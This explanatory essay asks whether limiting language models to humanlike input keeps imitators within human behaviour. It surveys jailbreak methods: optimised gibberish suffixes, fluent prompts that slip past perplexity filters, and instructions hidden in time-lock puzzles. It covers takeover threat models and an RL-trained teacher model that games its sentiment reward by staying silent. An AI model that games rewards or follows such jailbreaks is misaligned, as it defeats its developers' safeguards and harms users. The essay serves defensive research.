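# Does restricting language models to humanlike input keep their behaviour within human limits?

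## The human bound and the proposal to keep inputs humanlike

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Developers train one on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, adjusting it until its predictions fit what the writers wrote. The program produces new text by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. A model that learns in this way to predict and reproduce what people did is an imitator, and those people are its demonstrators.

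Some researchers think AI systems that imitate people are safe in a way that other powerful AI systems may not be. The human bound is the claim that a good imitator does nothing its demonstrators would not do, or at least does nothing more often than they would. But anyone can give a language model text unlike anything a person would write, and it is unclear what a copy of a person does then. One proposal is to accept only input that looks as if a person wrote it. How much this would help depends on which version of the bound is meant and on what "looks as if a person wrote it" means.

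### How imitation training works

Many machine learning systems imitate people, even if they aren't usually described that way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Language models likewise copy human writers.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) describes how to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, to imitate people. The developer takes a historical context (for text, everything up to some point in a document) and the action a person took there (the next word). The network computes a probability for every possible action. The developer then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the action the person took,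 and moves on to the next example. After training the network only on historical contexts, the developer deploys it to predict what a human would do in arbitrary ones.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes the scoring rule in terms of questions and answers. The imitator assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. A probability of one half gives a score of about −0.69, and one in a hundred gives about −4.6.

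The score depends only on what people did, which makes it lenient in one direction. Suppose every demonstrator answers some question the same way, and the imitator puts 99% on that answer and 1% on something no demonstrator would do. Its penalty is −log 0.99, about 0.01, which is next to nothing. The standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

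and it is not symmetric. With the demonstrators as $P$ and the imitator as $Q$, the divergence in this example is 0.01. Swap them and it is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does a thing to which the demonstrators give probability zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that a small KL(demonstrators‖imitator) is typically all one can expect from imitation training. The human bound is about the other direction: what the imitator does that people would not.

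### Cohen and Hutter's argument

The best-developed case for the human bound is that an imitator that took control of humanity and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so such an imitator would be easy to tell apart from a human. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator will likely imitate well, and that training pushes it towards "indistinguishability from humans", which is a safe target.

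The claim is only about how likely extinction is. An imitator could lie, steal or help a swindler and still be well within the bound, since people do all of those things.

Arbital's *Against mimicry* discusses a much broader form of the bound. In it, Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano rejects the idea because real machines cannot match people exactly, and a near miss can go wrong in odd ways. In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise lets the pile collapse. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way nearly indistinguishable from the person's. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is therefore to fail every time. The robot still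 does only things the person sometimes does, but it breaks the part of the human bound that limits how often, because it fails twenty times as often as the person.

Cohen and Hutter devote most of their article to six arguments that an imitator would still cause extinction. In most of them, a subroutine inside the imitator comes to pursue its own goals and hijacks the output. In one version this subroutine decides where to direct attention, and in another it is a planner that imitates well during training so that it can act freely later. One argument places the hostile agent in a hypothetical civilisation that the predictor treats as a plausible source of its data. None of the six involves a hostile user who chooses the input to make the imitation fail.

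The nearest is what Cohen and Hutter call the Character Destiny Argument, which they draw from a 2022 piece by the writer Gwern Branwen. In it, an imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story to its grim end. They think this is unlikely by default but grant that someone could deliberately cause it with opening text that sets up the story. They reply that even then the imitator writes only what a human author would write next, and that no human author knows a plan for taking over the real world. That seems right for an input of that kind, but it assumes that the imitator keeps imitating a human author, which a strange enough input puts in doubt.

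### What a person could do and what the demonstrators would do

The reply about the human author depends on what humans are able to do. The main argument doesn't separate ability from willingness. It relies on the fact that nobody has taken over the world, but that is partly because nobody could. Separating the two gives two standards for the bound, what humans can do and what they are willing to do.

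The older idea of the human bound concerns ability, and an imitator stays within it if it does only what a person could do. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and superhuman results typically come from running human action sequences faster and more reliably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sets a higher limit. A model that predicts humans might produce things no human in its data could have produced, since it might predict that more capable people will exist under some condition, but it cannot go beyond every conceivable human. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) doubts that even this limit holds, because language models imitate almost all written text rather than one person, and they can also use tools, write new ones, and search through possibilities faster than any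 human can.

If the demonstrators set the bound, an imitator stays within it by doing only what those particular people would do. For example, if the demonstrators are a hundred careful librarians answering letters, an abusive reply from their imitator breaks the bound, because these librarians wouldn't write one, even though some other person could. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses this standard when it says that an imitation learner should mostly act only as its mentor would.

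For a model that learned from the open web, the two standards are nearly the same. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) describes such a model's output as a distribution over the ways any person could continue the text, as opposed to the ways a person would. The similarity is not reassuring, because the model's demonstrators are everyone who wrote anything, including unkind people.

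A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. The answer is usually something a person could have written, so it stays within the limit of human ability. It goes beyond what the demonstrators would do only if they would have refused the request. When the demonstrators are everyone who writes on the web, many would not have refused, and a jailbroken answer may stay within both limits. The bound therefore constrains jailbreaks only when someone has chosen the demonstrators carefully. Jailbreaks don't undermine Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction in either case, since an ordinary jailbroken answer falls far short of taking over the world.

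### Why strange input threatens the bound

Training scores the imitator only on the kind of text people wrote, so its behaviour on other kinds of text is unchecked. Roboticists have raised the same concern. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) describes "pure" deep imitation as often a black box whose behaviour outside the training distribution people do not understand precisely enough, which is a serious problem when robots work near humans.

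Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble there. An imitator that reasons carefully about a novel setting must give real probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the information to rule them out. An optimizer can then find those actions and amplify them. In their experiment, Mixtral, a language model without chat training, played a teacher in conversation with a student. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning (training that rewards outcomes instead of matching examples) to get replies with positive sentiment from the student. They also capped how far the teacher could drift from the original model over a whole conversation, at a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

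The teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, and although falling silent used up KL divergence, staying silent added very little more. Even with a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of it to move towards silence. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the original model must have given this behaviour a low but not extremely low probability, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations goes like that. So the imitator plausibly gave an inhuman habit a higher probability than its demonstrators did. They say such behaviour is fairly unlikely to appear in ordinary samples from the imitator, and it took an optimiser to find it. A person who searches through thousands of inputs for one that makes the model misbehave is also a kind of optimiser, though Cohen and colleagues' theorem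 does not cover that case.

The standard example of a strange input is the optimised suffix, a string of characters, usually gibberish, that an attacker finds by computer search and adds to the end of a request to make the model comply. No demonstrator ever replied to a request ending in such a string, so training never tested how well the model imitates demonstrators on such requests.

There is some evidence that models process this sort of text differently. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared how language models process human-written prompts and prompts produced by a machine search, and found fairly deep differences at every stage. It suggests that the models accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language. The machine-generated prompts were meant to improve performance on ordinary tasks, and they did so better than the human-written ones. These results leave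 open whether the different processing is dangerous.

### Three senses of "humanlike"

If the bound fails on input unlike anything people wrote, a natural response is to keep such input out. Nobody seems to have published this proposal in quite these terms, but some published work comes close. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that imitation has many of the same safety benefits as its own approach, because an imitator tries to produce only the outputs of safe humans, but it does not propose screening the input. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does not restrict the input either. Its imitator understates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to query the demonstrator. Christiano at least explains what it would mean for a person to be in the same situation as his copycat machine. The person operates the machine by remote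 control, and the predictor works from the machine's sensor readings.

"Humanlike" can mean several things here, and they come apart quickly.

Humanlike input can mean *statistically likely text*. A program can check for this by computing perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Gibberish tends to score high, but people also paste in serial numbers and timestamps precise to the millisecond, which no model could predict. A single word repeated a thousand times is extremely predictable, though hardly anyone would write it.

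Humanlike input can mean *text a person could write*. Since a person can type any string, "could" has to mean something like "plausibly would have". This is a judgement about authorship, and it would admit the serial number but exclude most gibberish. It would also admit a sentence found by a computer search, as long as the sentence reads like something a person might have written.

"Humanlike" can also mean *a situation a demonstrator could meet*, which depends on the whole input and on these demonstrators in particular. One of the careful librarians could well receive a rude or very persuasive letter. But she would never find herself at the end of a transcript of several hundred exchanges in which she had apparently given answers quite unlike her own, even though a person could have written every line of it.

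The human bound requires inputs to be humanlike in the situation sense, because it is a claim about what the demonstrators would do. Training could test the imitation only in situations the demonstrators had been in, and then only on average. Software can most easily measure likelihood, though, and much of the difficulty with the proposal comes from the difference between likelihood and the situation sense.

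### Chat models and pure imitators

The evidence is further complicated because the chat models the public uses are not pure imitators. Cohen and colleagues described the leading language models of 2024 as reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive "base policy". In their description, an imitator receives further training that rewards some outputs and penalises straying too far from the base.

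Refusals come largely from the further training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) treats rigid refusals as outliers relative to the base model, because the model answers a wide range of harmful requests with nearly the same reply, one that its original training makes unlikely. The paper measures how natural a reply is partly by the probability the base model gives each word and partly by how closely the reply is tied to the particular request. A stock apology scores poorly on this measure even if similar sentences appear in the training data.

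So a successful jailbreak of a chat model has at least two possible explanations. The input may have stopped the model from behaving like a human at all, which would count against imitation as such. Or it may have removed only a shallow habit of refusing, leaving the base imitator to continue the text as some person could. A pure imitator of people who reliably refuse would have refusals throughout its training data, in those people's own words and fitted to each request, and these might be much harder to override. But it would also lack any specific training a chat model has had against known attacks, so its refusals might not be harder to override. Attack results on chat models are therefore indirect evidence about pure imitators, and could either overstate or understate how vulnerable they are.

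## What a limit on inputs can guarantee

Suppose a developer has trained an imitator on many human prompts and the demonstrators' answers, and on average it answers much as they would. Elementary probability gives a limit on how far the imitator could stray on a prompt that somebody else picks. The limit depends mainly on how much more common a given prompt becomes when the source of the prompts changes.

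### The imitator's average error

For a single prompt $x$, the total variation distance between the demonstrators and the imitator is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$d(x)=\max_A\bigl|D(A\mid x)-I(A\mid x)\bigr|$$

Here $D(A\mid x)$ is the probability that a demonstrator's answer to $x$ falls in some set of answers $A$, and $I(A\mid x)$ is the same probability for the imitator. The distance can't exceed 1. If demonstrators would answer a letter rudely 1% of the time and the imitator 4% of the time, the distance is at least 0.03.

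Total variation distance suits the human bound better than KL divergence does. If no demonstrator would ever do a particular thing, the imitator does it with probability at most $d(x)$. The distance is also the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so if a developer modifies the imitator and moves its answers by at most 0.02, its distance from the demonstrators grows by at most 0.02. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence lacks this last property, since two distributions can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other.

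Let $P$ be the distribution of human prompts, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance over it:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_x P(x)\,d(x)$$

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024), a statistical analysis of jailbreaking, uses the same average to measure how well a language model copies the text it learns from.

Training minimises the KL divergence rather than $\varepsilon$ itself, but Pinsker's inequality relates the two: $d(x)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(x)/2}$. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the inequality also holds for the averages. If the divergence averages 0.02 nats per answer, $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$.

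Getting a guarantee this way requires very close imitation. To establish an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, a developer would need an average divergence of $2\times10^{-12}$ nats. The divergence covers the whole answer, so the divergences at each step add up. If the imitator is off by 0.0001 nats per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), an answer of 200 tokens reaches 0.02 nats. At 0.01 nats per token the total is 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 1, which any model would satisfy.

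In practice, developers also cannot calculate the divergence from the training loss. The loss is the divergence plus the demonstrators' own unpredictability, which no amount of training removes, and nobody knows exactly how unpredictable human writing is. And developers see the loss only on a sample of prompts. Su and colleagues bound the gap between the average error on the sample and the average error on all human prompts, and they estimate that their bound is below 1 for realistic models. A bound must be below 1 to be informative, since the error can never be above 1.

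An $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ is therefore far smaller than any value a developer could establish from the loss. It is still useful for testing the proposal to admit only humanlike input, because a guarantee that fails for such a good imitator will also fail for a worse one.

### When the prompts come from somewhere else

Now let the prompts come from a different distribution $Q$, and suppose that no prompt is more than $M$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$. Then

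$$\sum_x Q(x)\,d(x)\;\le\;\sum_x M\,P(x)\,d(x)\;=\;M\varepsilon$$

The first step replaces each $Q(x)$ with something at least as large, and the second factors $M$ out of the sum. So the average error under the new prompts is at most $M$ times the average error under the old ones. The argument uses no facts about language or neural networks.

If a filter rejects a tenth of ordinary human prompts, those that pass become at most $1/0.9$ times as common, so $M$ is about 1.11 and the guarantee for ordinary users hardly changes. The filter doesn't help these users, because their average error was already $\varepsilon$ without it. Any benefit must come from its effect on inputs that $P$ does not describe.

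Su and colleagues use a version of this inequality for prompts about harmful subjects. If such prompts make up a share $\alpha$ of all human prompts, then $M=1/\alpha$. With one harmful prompt in a thousand and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, the average error on harmful prompts is at most 0.001. They conclude that a model that copies the web accurately will give harmful answers to harmful questions, because the web contains such answers. If the demonstrators were people who reliably refused, the same inequality would limit how often the model gave harmful answers.

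The inequality also covers moderately determined attempts to make the model fail. Suppose someone collects $N$ prompts at random from ordinary users and sends the one the model handles worst. A prompt can be sent only if it is among the $N$, which happens with probability at most $N\,P(x)$, so $M$ is at most $N$. With 1,000 prompts, the average error is at most 0.001, but with a million the limit reaches 1 and the inequality no longer guarantees anything.

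Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, designed a type of agent called a quantilizer around this sort of limit. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so $M=1/q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the result: choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. Quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on expected harm. According to *When to use quantilization*, the original theorems assume that the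 effects the designer left out of the agent's goal can only be harmful.

Nobody can make a hostile user choose prompts this way. But when a program writes the prompts, as when a larger system puts questions to an imitator, the program's developer could have the program quantilize over human questions. With $q=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the average error would be at most $10^{-4}$ per question.

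Two of the problems that MIRI lists also apply here. Everything depends on the base distribution, and ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If each question in a conversation can be 100 times as common as it is among people, the factors multiply, so a conversation of ten questions can be $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as common. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it generalises a version that assumes independent costs. A conversation seems unlikely to satisfy that assumption, because each answer depends on what came before.

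### One chosen prompt

A person who can type anything may send one particular prompt every time. Then $Q$ puts all its weight on $x$, and $M=1/P(x)$. The bound becomes

$$d(x)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{P(x)}$$

This bound follows even more directly from the definition of $\varepsilon$, since no term in a sum of non-negative terms can exceed the total. It can't be improved without further assumptions, because an imitator could be perfect on every other prompt and make all of its errors on $x$. If $x$ has probability below $\varepsilon$, the imitator could get it completely wrong and still have the same average error.

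A likelihood threshold puts a floor under $P(x)$. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a prompt of $n$ tokens with perplexity at most $T$ has probability at least $T^{-n}$. For every prompt that passes the filter,

$$d(x)\le\varepsilon\,T^{\,n}$$

This assumes that the filter's estimate of the probability matches the true one, which is generous to the filter.

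If the threshold is 20, the prompt has 50 tokens and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, then $20^{50}$ is about $10^{65}$ and the bound on the distance is about $10^{59}$. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. An imitator with this $\varepsilon$ could be completely wrong on about $10^{59}$ different 50-token prompts that would all pass.

Changing the settings doesn't make the bound useful in practice. To bring it below 0.01 at the same threshold, the filter would have to limit prompts to three tokens. If it still allowed 50 tokens, it would need a threshold of about 1.2, so each token would have to be about 83% predictable on average, and very few people write like that. Keeping both settings would require training a better imitator, with an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-67}$.

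An imitator may still behave well when the bound is empty. The derivation treats every prompt separately, as if the imitator's response to a sentence gave no clue about its response to the same sentence with a comma added. Real models generalise from one prompt to similar ones. Su and colleagues rely on this when they assume that a model gives sensible answers to prompts no corpus contains, such as a question about James Bond followed by a string of random symbols. The case for a perplexity filter therefore depends on the empirical claim that imitators' good behaviour generalises to all fluent text, including the fluent text an adversary would look for.

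### A menu of prompts

A much stricter limit does give a guarantee. Suppose that the customers of a bank can't type at all and have to choose from 1,000 questions, each equally common. Every question has probability $10^{-3}$, so with an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ no question can be off by more than

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-3}}=10^{-3}$$

This holds for the worst question on the menu, even if a hostile customer knows which one it is. If that customer asked it a thousand times, they could expect at most about one answer that no demonstrator would have given.

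The guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ is the average error over the menu itself. An imitator of the whole web might have a tiny average error over all human prompts and still do badly on these 1,000, because each might be extremely rare on the web. The questions also need to be about equally common. If customers pick one question once in 100,000 choices, the bound for that question is 0.1. If customers may ask two questions in a row, there are a million possible pairs, and with the same $\varepsilon$ averaged over equally common pairs, the bound rises to 1.

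A menu also lets the developer test every question on it, which would be impossible with $10^{65}$ fluent prompts. If a bad behaviour never appears in 3,000 sampled answers to a question, its probability for that question is below about 0.001, with 95% confidence. Testing all 1,000 questions this way takes 3 million answers, which a computer can generate.

Whether an error of 0.001 is acceptable depends on which outputs the imitator makes more likely. Total variation distance limits how much probability can move, but it is the same whether that probability moves to mild rudeness or to a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues prove that if total variation distance is the only constraint keeping an optimiser close to a trusted policy, every action that becomes more likely than under that policy is one that is best by the optimiser's own measure, which may be faulty. This holds even if the trusted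 policy is perfect.

### Accidents and choices

Many strange inputs reach a model without anybody intending harm. Files become corrupted, software garbles foreign alphabets, and people press keys by accident. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is garbage like this and that the imitator might do anything with it. The average error over all traffic could then be as high as about 0.001, nearly all of it from the garbage. A filter that catches 99% of the garbage, and hardly any human prompts, cuts this maximum roughly a hundredfold, to about $1.1\times10^{-5}$.

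This works because the cat doesn't know about the filter. The garbage that gets through just happens to look fluent, and there is no reason to expect it to be especially good at making the imitator misbehave. Someone trying to cause trouble can test prompts against the filter and discard the ones that fail. The 99% that the filter catches doesn't matter to them, because they need only one prompt that passes and also makes the imitator misbehave. The relevant number for them is the worst error among all prompts that pass, and the filter's bound on that error is $\varepsilon T^n$, which is useless.

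The filter still removes some of an attacker's options. If gibberish is the easiest way to make a model misbehave, an attacker who must write fluent text may need more time or skill, or may fail. That would be useful, but only experiments can show how large the effect is.

Researchers found the same gap between average and chosen inputs in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Su and colleagues, citing work that goes back to 2013, describe the standard attack: the attacker changes an image's pixels by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the program mislabels the picture. The altered picture looks natural, but a program that scores well on ordinary photographs can still mislabel it, because ordinary photographs hardly ever contain that exact pattern of changes. Image researchers can at least measure the distance between the altered picture and the original,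 and limit the attacker to small distances. Su and colleagues point out that this doesn't carry over easily to prompts, because a reader notices any change to the text.

Situations in ordinary life can also be both natural and new. Cohen and colleagues study this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the simpler ones. They prove that as its history grows, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so simple new events practically never run out. Whenever one occurs, an optimiser tied to the imitator can switch to a near-optimal and possibly dangerous policy with only a small increase in KL divergence, and the bound on that increase doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. In theory, the result doesn't apply to an imitator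 that asks a person when it is unsure. No one can build the idealised imitator, so the theorem is only suggestive about real ones. Still, a check for fluent text wouldn't exclude these events, since people can describe a new situation in normal sentences.

### Theorems about prompts that get through

The bound $\varepsilon/P(x)$ allows for bad prompts but does not show that any exist. Several published theorems prove, under certain assumptions, that they do.

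Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved writer with weight $1-\alpha$. Any model can be split this way, but the theorem requires two further conditions. First, the bad writer must behave badly on average whatever text comes before. Second, the two writers must stay distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence from the bad writer provides, on average, more than $\beta$ nats of evidence that the bad writer is the author, however many sentences it has already produced.

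Given these conditions, there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad writer, to within a margin $\eta$ on a scale from −1 to +1. Its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\eta+\log 4\right)$$

This follows from Bayes' rule. At first the odds that the bad writer is the author are small, about $\alpha$ to 1. Each sentence in the bad writer's style multiplies the odds by roughly $e^\beta$, so after about $\frac1\beta\log\frac1\alpha$ such sentences the two writers are equally likely. After a few more, the bad writer is almost certainly the author.

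Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities for Meta's LLaMA models, on behaviours such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They put $\log\frac1\alpha$ between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With a margin of 0.01, the formula gives about one to seven sentences. They also fine-tuned a copy of a chat model, Llama 2 13B, to behave badly, sampled sentences from the copy and fed them to the original. The original stopped behaving well after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. Adding a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

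A perplexity filter would struggle to catch these prompts. The mixture gives any text at least $\alpha$ times the probability that the bad writer gives it, so the text's total surprisal is at most $\log\frac1\alpha$ nats higher under the mixture than under the bad writer. Over 100 tokens, even the high estimate of 30 nats adds only 0.3 nats per token, which multiplies the perplexity by at most 1.35. If a text has a perplexity of 14 under the bad writer's distribution, its perplexity under the whole model would be below 19, and a filter with a threshold of 20 would let it through. According to a further theorem, most sufficiently long texts by the bad writer have the desired effect, so an attacker wouldn't need to find a rare one.

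The conclusion is open to several objections. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can extract the bad writer from a real model, so they used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in. Their guarantee covers only the next sentence the model produces. They also suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, since a smaller $\alpha$ requires a longer prompt. But they found $\beta$ to be about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training, a hint that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. The least realistic condition seems to be that the bad writer behaves badly after any text, since even unpleasant people respond to what they have just read.

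The theorem holds even if the imitator makes no mistakes. If some of the demonstrators behave badly, a prompt in a bad writer's style gets the answer such a person would have given, even if the total variation distance is zero. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) start from the similar premise that safety training makes bad outputs rarer without eliminating them. They found that harm fell as they gave filters more computation, then levelled off above zero, although they identified harm by keywords.

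Su and colleagues prove a second theorem, about models that have had safety training. They divide a prompt into its subject and its manner of asking, and they make three assumptions:

- The subject alone determines which answers are possible.
- Safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and the model still gives meaningful answers.
- By changing the manner of asking, an attacker can move the model's distribution over answers up to a distance $r$ towards the harmful ones.

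The attacker then succeeds with probability at least

$$1-\gamma_s\bigl(1-\Phi(a+\sqrt{n-1}\,r)\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ rises with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The probability is over which model the training happens to produce. Since $\sqrt{n-1}$ is large when there are many possible answers, even a small $r$ can push $\Phi$ close to 1.

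The factor $\gamma_s$ has much the same role as $M$. It is the largest ratio, within the safest region, between how often training produces a given distribution over answers and how often a uniform draw would. If training reliably produces very safe models, $\gamma_s$ is enormous and the theorem does not guarantee that the attacker will succeed. The result also depends heavily on the third assumption, that the attacker can move the model's answers by rewording. A limit on inputs would affect this ability, because it would leave fewer ways of asking and so perhaps a smaller $r$. The theorem gives no way to calculate how much smaller.

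*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that take at least a certain amount of computation to read. In this construction, a prompt can pass every quick test of humanlikeness and still carry an instruction hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

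Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people considered a theoretical edge case until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. But their theorem shows only that for some models, every fast filter fails, and an imitator trained in the usual way may not be one of those models. The theorem also depends on there being a great many innocent prompts in which to hide the harmful ones. If users can only choose from a menu of 1,000 questions, the filter only has to check whether a prompt is on the list.

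## Perplexity filters

A limit on how unlikely a prompt may be gives no useful guarantee against a carefully chosen prompt, because the bound $\varepsilon T^n$ is far above 1 at any ordinary length. The limit may still make a harmful prompt harder to find, and since 2023 researchers have tested this with perplexity filters, which reject any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. The filters do very well against gibberish from attackers who don't expect them, but much worse against attackers who do.

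### How to compute perplexity

To score a text, a program runs a language model over it and records the probability that the model gave to each token, given all the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −1.61, −2.30, −0.69 and −3.00, which average −1.90, so the text's perplexity is $e^{1.90}$, or about 6.7. On average, the model was about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely ones. Perplexity is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty, and it has no upper limit.

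A single unlikely token raises the perplexity of a short text much more than that of a long one. If the fourth token had a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the perplexity would be about 21. In a text of 400 tokens, the same change would raise the perplexity by only about 1%.

### Building a filter

A perplexity filter needs a threshold and a scoring model, which can be the model being protected or a separate one. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attackers who want fluent prompts typically compute perplexity with the model they are attacking, while defenders more often use one separate model for all prompts, which puts every prompt on the same scale. Perplexities from different language models are not comparable (*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024), so a threshold that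 suits one scoring model may be far too strict or too loose for another.

The developer usually sets the threshold by scoring a sample of prompts that the filter should admit and choosing a value that rejects few or none of them. The less closely the sample resembles what real users type, the more false alarms the filter will raise later.

A filter can score a prompt as a whole or in pieces. Because perplexity is an average, scoring the whole prompt can hide a short odd stretch. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and someone adds 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. If the gibberish follows 20 tokens of ordinary text, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 316. If it follows 480 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity is only about 25, and a threshold low enough to catch that would reject many normal prompts.

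A windowed filter avoids this by scoring each short stretch of the prompt, say ten tokens, and rejecting the prompt if any stretch is above the threshold. In the example, a window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of 5,000 however long the prompt is. But short windows are noisy. One unusual surname with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a ten-token window from 20 to about 59, but it raises that of a 200-token prompt only to about 21. A long prompt is also more likely to be rejected by mistake, because it contains many windows and any one of them can trigger a rejection.

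### Why gibberish is easy to catch

A computer search for a suffix that makes a model comply doesn't favour fluent text unless the searcher asks for it, and fluent strings are extremely rare. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. At most $20^{20}$ of them, or about $10^{26}$, can have a perplexity of 20 or less, since each of those has a probability of at least $20^{-20}$ and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So an unconstrained search almost always ends in gibberish, but a more careful search could still have up to $10^{26}$ fluent strings to look through.

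Perplexity is also the best possible statistic for one version of the problem, as *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes. Suppose that a text is either a string of tokens drawn at random, all equally likely, or a sample from the scoring model. The best test compares the probability of the text under the two hypotheses. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, random drawing gives every string of $n$ tokens a probability of $V^{-n}$. The scoring model gives the text a probability of $\mathrm{PPL}^{-n}$, which is just the definition of perplexity rearranged. The ratio is

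$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x)^{-n}}{V^{-n}}=\left(\frac{V}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}\right)^{n}$$

Among texts of the same length, those with lower perplexity have a higher ratio, so no other test can catch more random strings for the same number of false alarms.

The paper also reports a test on fingerprints, secret prompts that a model's owner can use to prove that someone else is running a copy of it. Some fingerprints are made with the same kind of search that produces optimised suffixes. A small scoring model, Llama-3.2-1B, separated 128 of these almost perfectly from real user queries in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. However, the optimality result covers only strings drawn at random, and an attacker can choose other strings.

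### The filter with a length check

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran an early test of the idea in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They generated 1,407 prompts with a published program for finding optimised suffixes and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. A few scored below 18 because they still ended in the row of exclamation marks that the program starts from. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these because they had not worked as attacks. All the others scored above 200.

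For comparison, they scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, including chatbot conversations, questions about passages and requests for code. Most of those in proper English had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short. A three-token message has few tokens to average over, so one odd token can raise its score into the thousands. Suffix attacks are always fairly long, because the attacker adds the suffix to a complete request. A high score is therefore much more suspicious in a long prompt than in a short one.

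Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a second classifier, a set of decision trees that uses both perplexity and length. They judged it by the F2 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, but missed attacks more heavily. The classifier scored 94.2% on the test data, compared with 87.2% for perplexity alone at the best threshold, about 1,000. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made prompts that they counted as attacks.

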